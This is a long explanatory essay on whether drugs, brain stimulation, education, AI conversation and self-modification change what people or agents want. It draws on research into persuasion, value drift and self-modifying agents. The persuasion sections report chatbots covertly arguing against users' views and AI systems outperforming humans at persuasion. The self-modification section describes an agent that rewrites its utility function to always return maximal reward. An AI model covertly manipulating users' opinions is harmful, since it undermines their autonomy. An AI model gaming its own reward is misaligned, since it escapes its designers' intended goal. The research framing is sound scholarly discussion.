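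The five limits restrict how a machine may pursue its goal, which is the person's "true experienced well-being". Kanwal and Tran say this includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. Nobody can observe it directly, so the machine has to estimate it, and somebody has to decide how much flourishing counts when a person would rather have something else. The hardest question is now about well-being instead of preference, and the proposal does not answer it. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their limits are not the only correct ones and that designers need further commitments about which changes count as improvements. Even so, a limit on deception or on rapid change can protect people from a machine that estimates their well-being wrongly, so the limits may be worth having before anyone agrees on the goal.

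*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) asks which judgements an AI should follow when a person's answers to the same moral questions change over time. Its answer depends on why they changed. If the later answers reflect a better-formed view, the AI should follow them. If the person has stopped considering all the information in front of them, it may be better to follow the answers they gave when they still considered it. This fits how people judge one another, and it would separate a Bob who had examined the evidence from one who had merely seen the same video forty times. But two people can give identical answers for different reasons, so a machine would need to know a good deal about how each of them reached their view. The test also needs a normative assumption about which causes are good.

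Preferences also spread between people. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) examines how the effects of stronger or weaker AI alignment in a population depend on a changing environment, who is connected to whom and how much people differ. Any test that compares Ana with the person she would have been without AI is harder to apply across a population, because she could switch her own assistant off for a year and still pick up opinions from friends, colleagues and a brother who had kept theirs on.

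## What do drugs, brain stimulation and persuasion do to what people want?

Bob, who became a conspiracy theorist, was invented, so each version of him had exact scores. Researchers who study real changes have to rely on reports from people and their relatives, and on people's choices in a few tests. They still have good evidence that a pill can give someone a powerful new desire within months.

### Dopamine agonists and gambling

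Parkinson's disease destroys brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses to control movement and to learn about rewards. *Dopamine agonists* are drugs that relieve the symptoms by imitating dopamine. *Impulse Control Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* (2019) describes Ms A, a conscientious woman with no history of significant gambling, who began taking the agonist pramipexole. Within about six months she was staying longer at casinos and spending more than she had planned. Over the next two years, as her dose rose, she lost $1 million, some of it from her family's business. She understood that this was harmful but could not stop. The urge to gamble disappeared within 10 to 14 days of her stopping the drug. Similar behaviour returned when she briefly tried another agonist.

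The DOMINION study estimated how common these problems are by interviewing 3,090 treated Parkinson's patients in the United States and Canada. According to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*, a drug manufacturer supported the study, and the researchers picked patients at random during clinic visits. The study found compulsive buying in 5.7% of patients, gambling in 5.0%, binge eating in 4.3% and compulsive sexual behaviour in 3.5%. At least one of these problems affected 17.1% of patients on a dopamine agonist and 6.9% of the others. MDedge's *Parkinson's Tx May Raise Risk of Impulse Control* reports compulsive buying in 7.2% of patients on an agonist and 2.9% of the others.

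If the two groups were otherwise alike, agonists caused about one extra case for every ten people who took them. They may not have been alike, since doctors tend to give agonists to younger patients, who are at greater risk anyway. But other evidence also suggests that the drugs are responsible:

- In Luxembourg, Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020), in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*, found rates of 15.4% and 6.9% among 470 patients, and the problems became more common among agonist users over two years.
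- A Spanish study, *Non-motor symptom burden in patients with Parkinson’s disease with impulse control disorders*, found such disorders in 12.7% of 613 patients and 1.6% of 179 people without the disease. The risk rose with the dose of agonist, although DOMINION found no such pattern.
- Two studies of newly diagnosed patients who had not yet taken any medication found no more of these symptoms than in healthy people.
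- Beccuti, Guaraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases*, found the symptoms in people who took agonists for hormonal disorders, so Parkinson's disease is not a necessary part of the cause.

It is harder to say whether the drugs change people's beliefs or their preferences. Untreated patients learn from punishments as well as healthy people do, but learn less from rewards. Agonists reverse this. A patient on the drug might therefore remember a slot machine's wins better than its losses and overestimate the chance of winning, which would be a mistaken belief. But patients with these disorders also become keener on immediate rewards, which looks more like a change in preference.

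Ms A does not seem to have thought gambling was good for her. She also felt driven to eat junk food while losing her enjoyment of even her favourite dishes. Her cravings had changed much more than her judgement, so a machine that learned from her behaviour would have catered to cravings the drug had caused. It would have done better to ask her what she thought of her behaviour.

### Deep brain stimulation

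*Deep brain stimulation* sends a weak current through electrodes that surgeons implant in the brain. Doctors use it mainly for Parkinson's disease and can switch it off by remote control, so researchers can compare the same person with and without it.

In 2014 Dutch doctors described a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder who became devoted to the music of Johnny Cash after he began deep brain stimulation. When the batteries ran down, he went back to his old favourites. In another Dutch case, from 2004, stimulation relieved a man's severe Parkinson's symptoms but made him manic. With the stimulation off, he was clear-headed but bedridden. When his doctors asked him in that state which he preferred, he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. His case is unusual because he could be asked about the change while free of its effects, and he approved of it.

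Studies of groups give weaker evidence. *Personality Changes after Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease* tested 40 patients before surgery and after three months of stimulation. They scored lower on persistence and on self-transcendence, a trait related to spirituality, and relatives reported that the patients planned ahead less. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* asked 32 patients and their relatives about changes since treatment. Both groups reported that the patients had become less conscientious and more neurotic, although they disagreed about how much. Only 17 of these patients had received stimulation. The other 15 had pumps that deliver levodopa, a drug the body turns into dopamine. If both treatments were followed by similar changes, the electrodes may not be the cause.

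*Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?* (Wilt, Merner and colleagues, 2021) lists the lack of randomised trials among the main limitations of this research. Without a comparison group, it is hard to separate the effects of stimulation from those of the disease, the operation and the change in medication that usually follows. Patients often need less dopamine medication after surgery, which probably explains why compulsive gambling and similar problems usually improve, although stimulation itself may cause these problems in a minority of patients.

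Ethicists have argued about whether such changes threaten a person's identity. *Losing Meaning*, a philosophical paper, notes that some patients have felt alienated, or "like a robot", but that people dispute how far stimulation causes such changes. In 2018 the ethicist Frederic Gilbert and colleagues argued that the literature had exaggerated the problem, with many papers repeating the same few cases and very few collecting new evidence. Clinicians replying in *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams* stressed that Parkinson's disease itself can alter mood, personality and thinking, so a patient who seems different after surgery might have changed without it. Part of the difficulty is that scholars have not agreed on a definition of personality, as *Deep Brain Stimulation*, a 2025 review, observes.

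Gilbert's criticism is persuasive about identity, which hardly anyone has measured. It is weaker against the narrower claim that stimulation can change particular wants, because a taste that appears when the stimulator has power and disappears when the battery runs out is hard to attribute to the disease.

### Psychedelics

Most of the research on psychedelics and outlook has studied beliefs. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people online before and after they took a psychedelic. Afterwards, people were less inclined to think that everything is physical and more inclined towards panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. These changes lasted at least six months. People also became more fatalistic, but only temporarily. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism* reports that the researchers also found a shift away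 from physicalism in a placebo-controlled trial. The trial is better evidence because people who plan a psychedelic trip may already expect it to change their outlook.

The result may not hold generally. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research* cites a later study by Sandeep Nayak and colleagues that followed people over time and found little or no change in such beliefs. One of the group's earlier studies had found large differences, but it was cross-sectional.

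There is less evidence about values. In 2011 Katherine MacLean and colleagues reported that people who had a mystical experience on psilocybin, the drug in magic mushrooms, scored higher on openness, a trait that includes curiosity and love of art. Their scores were still higher more than a year later. But all 52 volunteers had taken a high dose by then, so the study had no untreated group to compare them with.

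Someone who comes to believe that rivers have minds after taking a drug may start campaigning against dams without caring any more about minds than before. To find out whether the drug had changed what people valued, researchers would have to ask them, before and after the trip, how they would treat a river if it had a mind. These studies did not include such questions.

### Raising intelligence

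The emulation debate was partly about whether people would want the same things if they became much cleverer. Nobody knows how to raise an adult's intelligence that far, so economists have compared people who already differ. *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (Dohmen, Falk and colleagues, 2010) gave about 1,000 German adults two short tests of ability and a series of choices with real money at stake. People with lower scores were more impatient and less willing to take risks, even after adjusting for education and income.

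*On the Relationship between Cognitive Ability and Risk Preference* (2018), a later review by the same economists, concluded that people with higher cognitive ability tend to take more risks when the odds favour them but avoid harmful risks. They may want much the same things as everyone else and calculate better.

Errors can even produce a correlation between ability and caution where none exists. Suppose a test offers ten choices between a safe sum and a gamble, and somebody who cares only about the average payout would take the safe sum twice. A person with the same attitude who is confused by the test and picks at random will take it about five times, and so will look cautious. If the designers change the amounts so that the first person would take the safe sum eight times, the confused person will still take it about five times, and will look reckless. Ola Andersson and colleagues showed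 in 2016 that the apparent link can depend on the test's design in this way.

The direction of cause is also uncertain. Patient children may study harder and so do better on tests, or parents may encourage both patience and learning. Studying the effects of schooling partly addresses this problem, because a 2018 analysis by Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that each extra year raises IQ by one to five points. Francisco Perez-Arce studied applicants to a college in Mexico City that admitted students by lottery, and found that the lottery winners later made more patient choices. Seeun Jung studied a British reform that kept pupils in school longer, and found that the extra education made people more cautious about risk, the opposite of what the German correlation suggests.

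Education probably changes some economic preferences, or at least the choices economists use to measure them. But it also changes people's friends, jobs and knowledge. Someone who learns how compound interest works may wait longer for a larger sum without caring more about the future.

Correlations between intelligence and patience or risk-taking, whether positive or negative, cannot show that enhancement would preserve anyone's aims. They compare different people, so they don't measure what would happen to one person who became cleverer, and they cover only the ordinary human range. Patience and risk-taking also affect how people pursue their goals much more than which goals they have. Of two equally patient people, one might be saving to buy a house and the other to fund a revolution.

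### Conversations with AI

Experiments on persuasion are much larger and usually have proper comparison groups. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes experiments in which nearly 77,000 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds. The researchers compared their opinions with those of people who had no such conversation. One version of GPT-4o moved opinion by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale. In a follow-up to one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

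Language models persuaded people best when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. This suggests that the models mostly changed people's beliefs rather than their underlying preferences. If a chatbot convinces Ana that a new tax will raise rents, she may turn against the tax because she still wants cheap housing.

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, measured behaviour as well. In two experiments with 14,779 people, a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 and 19.7 percentage points, compared with a chat about something neutral. The methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Piling up information about the issue worked well on opinions but was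 the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. (With so few strategies to compare, the researchers could have missed a moderate relationship.)

Most of the extra signatures came from people who already supported the cause. The AI got them to act on an existing preference, but an observer who inferred preferences from behaviour might wrongly conclude that the AI had given them a new one.

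AI is now better at persuasion than professionals. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 competed with a canvassing firm to raise money for charity, and the share who donated was 6 percentage points higher with the AI. But these participants had agreed to the conversation, and *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable effects outside such studies.

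Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recruited 3,160 American voters to use a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. A single open argument at the end moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations among people from another group.

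Users rarely saw the hidden arguments. Although the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy, 40% of users never saw basic income mentioned. But rarity cannot fully explain the result, because users whose conversations offered more openings for the arguments saw more than twice as many and were no more persuaded.

The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, which gave it an advantage in the comparison. If 40% of the effect lasted a month, as in the earlier experiment, the remainder would still be about four times the effect of the hidden campaign. In a separate test, Velez and colleagues paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot instructed to praise it. The effect was 0.17 standard deviations at first and 0.10 three weeks later.

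### Writing with AI

A writing assistant can influence a user's views on the subject they are writing about. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had an assistant whose suggestions favoured one side, and this affected both what they wrote and the opinions they reported afterwards.

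*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, extended this to other issues in two experiments with 2,582 people. The issues included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. People who wrote with the assistant again moved towards the positions its suggestions favoured. Similar suggestions had less effect when people read them as ordinary text, and warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift.

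*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation, based partly on records of 1,291 writing sessions. People with an assistant stop searching their memories for ideas and start judging and developing the ones it suggests. They resemble the people who explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected. Both groups may take on a view by giving reasons for it.

The attitude surveys came straight after the writing, so they do not show how long the effect lasts. They also cannot distinguish changes in belief from changes in preference. Someone who turns against the death penalty might have learned that it doesn't deter murder, or come to care less about retribution.

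### Wanting more AI

The best evidence that AI changes preferences concerns the desire for AI itself. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 2,028 British adults talked to a language model every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity so that it acted warm and eager for a relationship with some people and cool and formal with others.

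In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points. Yet people with a warm version became sadder about the conversations ending, and by the end of the month their intention to seek AI companionship was almost 6 points higher than among people with a cool one. They were no less lonely or depressed. Like Ms A with her food, they came to want something more while enjoying it less, though the effect was far milder. A separate group who talked to the model only once showed no such effect a month later. Nobody checked how long the effect lasted in those who had talked to it daily.

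In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), Shi, Fang and colleagues worked with OpenAI on a 28-day study of 981 people, who talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers assigned the type of topic at random. Before and after the study, people said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters, and whether they would choose to talk to a person. They could choose both.

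| Daily topic | Would choose AI: before | After | Would choose a person: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% | 43.2% | 82.6% | 72.3% |
| Anything they liked | 24.9% | 34.4% | 80.5% | 75.1% |
| Not personal | 20.2% | 19.0% | 83.1% | 81.6% |

People who discussed impersonal topics hardly changed, so familiarity with ChatGPT cannot explain the shift. But it may have begun with a change in beliefs. In laboratory experiments by the same researchers, people who talked to an AI for five minutes about an emotional experience concluded that AI was more supportive than they had expected. Afterwards, 70% of them chose AI for next time, compared with 46% of those who had talked to a stranger. Some of the first group had probably just corrected a low opinion of AI, and would have chosen it from the start had they known what it was like. Kirk and colleagues' result is harder to explain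 that way, because their participants came to want the warm AI more while finding it less rewarding.

### What the instruments can detect

Small studies can miss large changes that affect only a few patients. A before-and-after study of 40 patients has an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of about 0.44 standard deviations. If a treatment moved two of those patients by two standard deviations and did not affect the others, the average would shift by only 0.1 standard deviations, and the study would probably miss the change. Compulsive gambling affected about the same proportion of patients in DOMINION, one in twenty. Averages can also hide changes in opposite directions, as when half the patients become bolder and half more timid.

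People's own reports of whether they have changed may be unreliable, because the change can affect how they judge themselves. Someone who has become impulsive may no longer regard their behaviour as impulsive, and doctors find that patients and relatives often disagree about these symptoms. Ineichen, Baumann-Vogel and Christen (2016), in *Deep Brain Stimulation*, called for better instruments to detect complex changes in personality. Asking relatives and recording real behaviour would also help.

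Such tests would still cover only a few everyday preferences. Velez and colleagues asked three questions about basic income, which would not have shown whether their chatbot had made people less fond of their neighbours. A test that finds a change is therefore much more informative than one that doesn't. When Ms A first asked whether pramipexole could cause compulsive behaviour, her neurologist said it could not. DOMINION found the gamblers because doctors had by then published enough cases to show that patients should be asked about gambling.

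## What would show that a changed mind has kept its preferences?

Ms A's gambling was easy to notice, but an operation that made Ana much cleverer might change what she wanted without anyone noticing, including Ana. In the 2010 emulation debate, andreas argued that planning such changes makes little sense with or without a formal theory of preference. Nobody can strongly believe that a given change to a mind will leave its preferences intact without such a theory, and anyone who had the theory could put it to better use, such as building a machine that acts on human preferences directly.

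The defender of emulation accepted that enhancement could go horribly wrong, but the question was how likely that was and how long the theory would take. Ideally, researchers would finish the theory first, but somebody might cause a disaster with advanced AI while they were still working on it.

Suppose the risk of such a disaster is 2% a year, and that enhanced people could end it immediately. Waiting thirty years for the theory then carries a risk of about 45%, and waiting ten years a risk of about 18%. If enhancement has a 30% chance of ruining people's preferences, and that would be as bad as the disaster, enhancement is better than the long wait but worse than the short one. So the defender was right about what the decision depends on. But nobody had any evidence for a figure like 30%, and andreas argued that such evidence is hard to get without knowing what to measure. The two agreed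 that they differed over this probability, and andreas saw no way to settle it.

Both halves of andreas's argument are a little too strong. People have good reason to believe, without any theory, that new glasses won't change what they care about. A theory could also be good enough to show that a drug causes gambling but still be far too crude to give to a powerful machine.

### A formal test

Let m be a mind, T a change to it, and f an extraction method, which takes a mind and returns its preferences. According to f, the change preserves the preferences if f(T(m)) and f(m) rank everything alike. That is, for every X and Y in the domain,

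X ≽ Y under f(T(m)) if and only if X ≽ Y under f(m).

The test compares rankings rather than utilities because many sets of utilities can represent the same ranking. If Ana could not rank her two job offers before the operation and can afterwards, the operation fails the test, even though she has reversed none of her preferences. A looser test would require only that she keep all her old strict preferences. It would suit ordinary growing up much better, but it would also pass an operation that filled every gap in her ranking in favour of the operation's designer.

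Greater intelligence may also give Ana new concepts. Someone would then have to translate between her old and new ways of describing the world before comparing the rankings, and de Blanc's corridor example showed how a translation that looks reasonable can fail to preserve a goal's purpose.

The verdict also depends on f. Suppose Ana can choose between something worth 4 to her for certain and a gamble that she thinks has a 0.3 chance of winning a prize worth 10 to her. Losing is worth nothing. She turns down the gamble, but after a course of treatment she accepts the same gamble. At least two explanations fit this change.

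| | Chance of winning, in her view | Worth of the prize | Worth of the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before treatment | 0.3 | 10 | 3 |
| After, if her belief changed | 0.6 | 10 | 6 |
| After, if her preference changed | 0.3 | 20 | 6 |

An extraction method that returns the middle row implies that the treatment preserved Ana's preferences, while one that returns the bottom row implies that it changed them. Offering her the same prize in a lottery with a known chance of 0.3 can help distinguish the two. She should refuse if only her belief about the original gamble changed, and accept if the prize is now worth 20 to her. But she might also accept because the treatment makes her treat every 0.3 chance as if it were 0.6. Observing more of her choices won't settle whether that is an error or a new taste for risk, because the answer depends on a normative assumption.

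The degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann described give absurd results. If f always returns complete indifference, every change counts as preserving preferences, including a lobotomy. If f returns a reward for doing exactly what the person does, Ana's preferences count as changed when she learns a quicker way to work. Anyone who reports that a treatment preserves preferences therefore has to say which f they used and why it is a good one.

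Some changes should pass under almost any sensible f. Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers a perfect emulation, in which a computational element duplicates the inputs and outputs of every neuron and of anything else in the brain that matters. If f depends only on how the parts of a mind work together, it has to return the same preferences for the brain and the emulation, whatever those preferences are. So in this case people could believe that a change preserves preference without having a theory of preference. (Someone who thinks that software cannot be conscious may deny that the emulation has preferences at all. Chalmers is more inclined to think that it would be conscious.)

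The argument fails once somebody makes the emulation smarter, because its parts no longer do what the original parts did. f then has to determine which differences matter.

### Do small changes add up?

One response is to make the changes very small. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that work the same way. It seems natural to say that Dave is the same person after each replacement as he was before it. If every step preserves identity, the fully artificial Dave after a hundred months is the original Dave. Chalmers thinks it reasonable to hold that a person also survives enhancement if their mind is overhauled one component at a time, with reasonable psychological continuity at each stage.

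The same reasoning works for preferences if every step preserves them exactly. If each month's ranking is only close to the previous month's, the hundredth may be very far from the first. A person can also remain the same person while their preferences change, as Parfit did when he stopped wanting to be a poet.

In *When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?* (2012), the AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed a criterion that also relies on gradual change. He used category theory and probability theory to argue that a mind that grows approximately smoothly will have continuity of self and will roughly understand its own growth as it happens. He offered this as a research direction for people who want neither to stay exactly as they are nor to grow without limit. Ana would probably be more willing to change if she could understand every stage, but a mind could understand each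 step and still end up with aims that the original would have hated.

Nesov thought this was the likely result without rigorous control. In the emulation debate, Nesov compared *value drift*, change over time in an agent's ultimate aims, to a random walk. Suppose one number measures how far Ana's preferences have moved from where they began, and each enhancement adds a random step with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The variances add, so the standard deviation is √n after n steps, or 10 after 100 steps.

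Now suppose something corrects a tenth of the deviation at each step. If x is the deviation and e the new random step, then

next x = 0.9x + e.

The variance V settles where V = 0.81V + 1, which gives V = 5.26 and a standard deviation of about 2.3.

| Steps | Standard deviation with no correction | With a tenth corrected at each step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.3 |
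| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3 |

A push in one direction is worse than random error. If every enhancement also makes Ana more ambitious by 0.1, this adds 10 to her average deviation after 100 steps and 1,000 after 10,000. With the same correction, the added deviation levels off at 1. Small changes can add up to a large one, but even a weak correction prevents this, so Nesov's conclusion depends on there being no correction.

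Nesov had a reason to expect that people whose preferences had drifted would not try to restore them. Once Ana's preferences have changed slightly, she judges by the new ones, and by that standard going back would be a loss. She might stop further drift by locking in her new preferences, and Nesov thought that people who had already drifted should do this as soon as possible, although they would be locking in the wrong preferences.

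The opponent asked how Nesov could know that human preferences would never settle down by themselves, and observed that they had changed over the centuries without anyone seeming to mind. People's contentment is weak evidence, because they judge past changes by the preferences that resulted. A better argument for the opponent's side is that every generation is born with much the same hunger, fear of pain and attachment to whoever looks after it, which probably pulls societies back towards some common concerns even when their ideas change greatly. An emulation that somebody has edited for years need not have these inborn traits.

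The opponent suggested keeping a large and varied population, so that the whole could correct individuals who went astray. If 1,000 people each drift independently by 10, their average drifts by only about 0.3. This works for accidents that happen to people separately, but not for a side effect of an operation they have all had.

The remaining candidate is a deliberate correction based on a record of the original preferences. It can tolerate a lot of random measurement error. If the error in each measurement has a standard deviation of 10, Ana's deviation still levels off at about 3.2. But if the instrument is always wrong by 5 in the same direction, the correction steadily moves her to a point 5 away from where she started. A poor f could therefore cause the drift it was supposed to prevent, and the drift would not appear in the readings.

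### Agents that rewrite themselves

Theorists have proved some results about artificial agents that can change their own programs. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goal, because the goal is more likely to be achieved if future versions of the system also pursue it. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, put this argument into mathematical form and looked for cases where it fails.

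One of their examples is an agent that plays chess by typing its moves and aims to maximise a reward between 0 and 1. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Whether it should use the command depends on how it evaluates the future. Suppose it expects an average reward of 0.6 per step from playing chess, would stop playing if it used the command, and has a discount factor of 0.9. A constant reward of r per step is then worth r/(1 − 0.9), or 10r.

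| How the agent evaluates the future | Keep playing | Replace the utility function | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| By whatever utility function it will have then | 6 | 10 | Replaces it |
| By its current function, but without foreseeing that its behaviour will change | 6 | 6 | Indifferent, so it may replace it |
| By its current function, foreseeing that it will stop playing | 6 | 0 | Keeps it |

Everitt and colleagues conclude that the ability to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent evaluates the future as in the last row. They also improve on a result by Bill Hibbard, who had shown that at least one optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified. They define agents for which every optimal policy leaves the agent unmodified, except for changes that make no real difference to behaviour, such as a faster way to compute the same move.

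This supports Omohundro for a well-designed agent, but it depends on assumptions that an actual mind might not meet. In the model, the agent's beliefs about the world cannot depend on how it has modified itself, whereas a drug that alters a person's cravings may also distort their expectations.

A harder problem is how an agent can trust a successor cleverer than itself. Suppose a machine will replace itself only if it can prove that the replacement is safe. It cannot predict everything the replacement will do, but it could try to prove that the replacement will also act only on proofs, and that whatever the replacement proves is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, however, a consistent formal system of the usual kind can prove "if this system proves P, then P is true" only when it can already prove P. The machine therefore cannot establish in general that a successor using the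 same system is right. LessWrong's *tiling agents* calls this the Löbian obstacle, and uses "tiling" for agents that keep creating similar or better versions of themselves. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff worked on the obstacle in 2013 and found only partial ways round it. In one, each version trusts only a slightly weaker system than its own, so the trust runs out after enough versions.

Stuart Armstrong noticed that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) build on this and sketch proofs for agents that maximise expected utility in the way Wei Dai proposed. They define trust between two versions of an agent as one version not preferring to modify the other, given the chance. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends on what it does and not on how it is built. Then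 for any policy that involves self-modification, there is a policy without it that produces the same outward behaviour and does equally well. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once therefore never strictly prefers to modify itself.

Demski and colleagues do not find this very satisfying, because an agent that settles everything in a single calculation has no later self to trust. An agent that decides one step at a time may have good reason to change. Suppose it chooses between a red and a green button twice, with no memory of its other choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the chance that it presses green the other time is less than one in three, it does better to press red, and may end up with $5. It would gain by turning itself into an agent that plans both choices together. To exclude such cases, Demski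 and colleagues add an assumption that the agent's choices are already well coordinated, and they admit that their argument depends mostly on this assumption.

Some researchers doubt that any of this logic matters in practice. In a discussion of the Löbian obstacle, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student working on related problems in machine learning, pointed out that an AI could restrict itself to modifications that are easy to check. He noted that programmers already verify quite complex software by reducing it to simpler models. He also found it odd that a problem could be so important when it never seems to come up in ordinary human reasoning.

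Steinhardt's opponent replied by imagining an emulated Steinhardt who tries to become superintelligent through a billion mostly small changes while keeping the same values. Either careful human reasoning lets through too many mistakes, or he realises how much confidence each change requires and gives up long before the billionth. The arithmetic supports this argument. If each change has a one in a million chance of damaging his values, he should expect about a thousand damaging changes. For a 99% chance of none, the risk per change has to be around one in a hundred billion, which demands more certainty than psychology or surgery offers about a person. The opponent thought that only formal proofs could provide such confidence. But the calculation assumes that damage is permanent, and the requirement would be much less severe if the emulation could detect and undo mistakes.

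All these results assume an agent whose utility function somebody has written down. Ana also has the motive Omohundro described, since she would rather not become indifferent to her brother, but she can't tell which changes would make her so. An engineer can hold a designed agent's goal fixed while changing the rest, but Carlsmith pointed out that people's values are mixed up with everything else in their minds. Today's language models are closer to brains in this respect, because nobody has stored their goals in one place either.

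### Proving a theorem and stating it

In 2010, proving something about a system as complicated as a brain might have seemed too difficult, even if someone had known what to prove. AI has since made proofs much easier to find. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day.

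The certificate covers four points. Computers can check three of them: the code compiles, it proves the required statement, and several independent programs accept the proof. People had to judge the fourth, that the statement really is the Riemann hypothesis. This was fairly easy because the statement is only a few lines long and was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library, where number theorists had examined it carefully.

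Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, shows how a formal statement can differ from the intended one. Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A natural way of writing this in Lean allows a, b and c to be zero, which makes the statement false because 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the faulty statement, although nobody could prove it. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and for around 38 of the 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem at all. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) describe AI as remarkably good at proving theorems, but complain that many of the formal and informal versions in that release differ in subtle or significant ways.

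These are statements about numbers and shapes, which mathematicians have spent centuries defining. A theorem that an operation preserves Ana's preferences would need a definition of f, a model of her brain and a model of the operation. Mathlib has no definition of what a person prefers, and there is no accepted definition for experts to check a new one against. Mistakes would also be harder to catch. A search for a proof of the faulty version of Fermat's theorem fails because that version is false, but a faulty definition of preference can make the theorem true and easy to prove. For example, if f returns indifference for everyone, a computer can prove in a few lines that the operation preserves Ana's preferences, and every proof checker will correctly accept the proof.

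So stating what to prove now seems harder than finding a proof. Any proof would apply only to the model of Ana's brain, and only experiments could show how well that model fits her.

Good provers could still help check the statement. Xena cites the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem whose Lean version depends on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. The post's author knows of no one who claims to have checked them all carefully, and the best evidence that they are right is that an AI system proved the theorem from them. Researchers could similarly ask an AI what follows from a proposed f, and reject the proposal if, for example, it implies that most people want to step in front of cars. This would expose many bad definitions, but it would not help researchers choose between two that differ only in cases where people have no clear judgement.

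### The state of whole brain emulation

An emulation would at least give researchers something to measure. Chalmers describes several ways to make one. A laboratory could freeze a brain, slice it thinly, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the recording into a computer. Tiny devices could instead replace the neurons one at a time in a living person. A scanner that recorded everything without damaging the brain would be best, but no such technology was in sight when Chalmers wrote.

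Nobody has emulated a human brain. Most work so far has applied the slicing method to much smaller brains. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned it into a simple simulation that correctly predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming. In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, containing about 200,000 cells and 523 million connections, along with recordings of about 75,000 neurons made while the mouse was alive. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, over 600,000 times as many as the fly's, and more than a million times the volume of the mouse sample.

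A wiring diagram shows which neurons connect, but not everything about how they behave. Shiu's simulation gave every neuron the same basic properties and left out the slower effects of chemicals such as dopamine. These simplifications hardly matter for predicting how a fly puts out its tongue, but they could matter a great deal for preference. Ms A lost her urge to gamble soon after she stopped taking her drug, probably too soon for much of her brain's wiring to have changed. An emulation that copied her connections perfectly but got the chemistry slightly wrong might have her memories but different cravings.

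If emulation did work, researchers could run a much better experiment than doctors can now. They could start two copies of Ana from the same state, enhance one, and ask both the same questions. A third copy, also unenhanced, would show how much her answers vary by chance. This design would remove the doubts about disease, expectation and other treatments that make studies of brain stimulation so hard to interpret. But it would also create several people with Ana's memories. Chalmers imagines someone whose brain survives being uploaded, and thinks the digital version would presumably have some rights. If so, researchers could not simply delete an enhanced Ana if her answers were not what they hoped for.

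Unenhanced emulations might also help. One commenter in the 2010 discussion suggested that emulated researchers running at high speed could spend an enormous amount of subjective time designing safe AI. Running faster lets a mind finish more in a year, but need not change its preferences. Nesov agreed that this could work if somebody kept close control of the technology, but expected that to be very hard, since faster researchers elsewhere could also build dangerous AI sooner.

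### Evidence short of a proof

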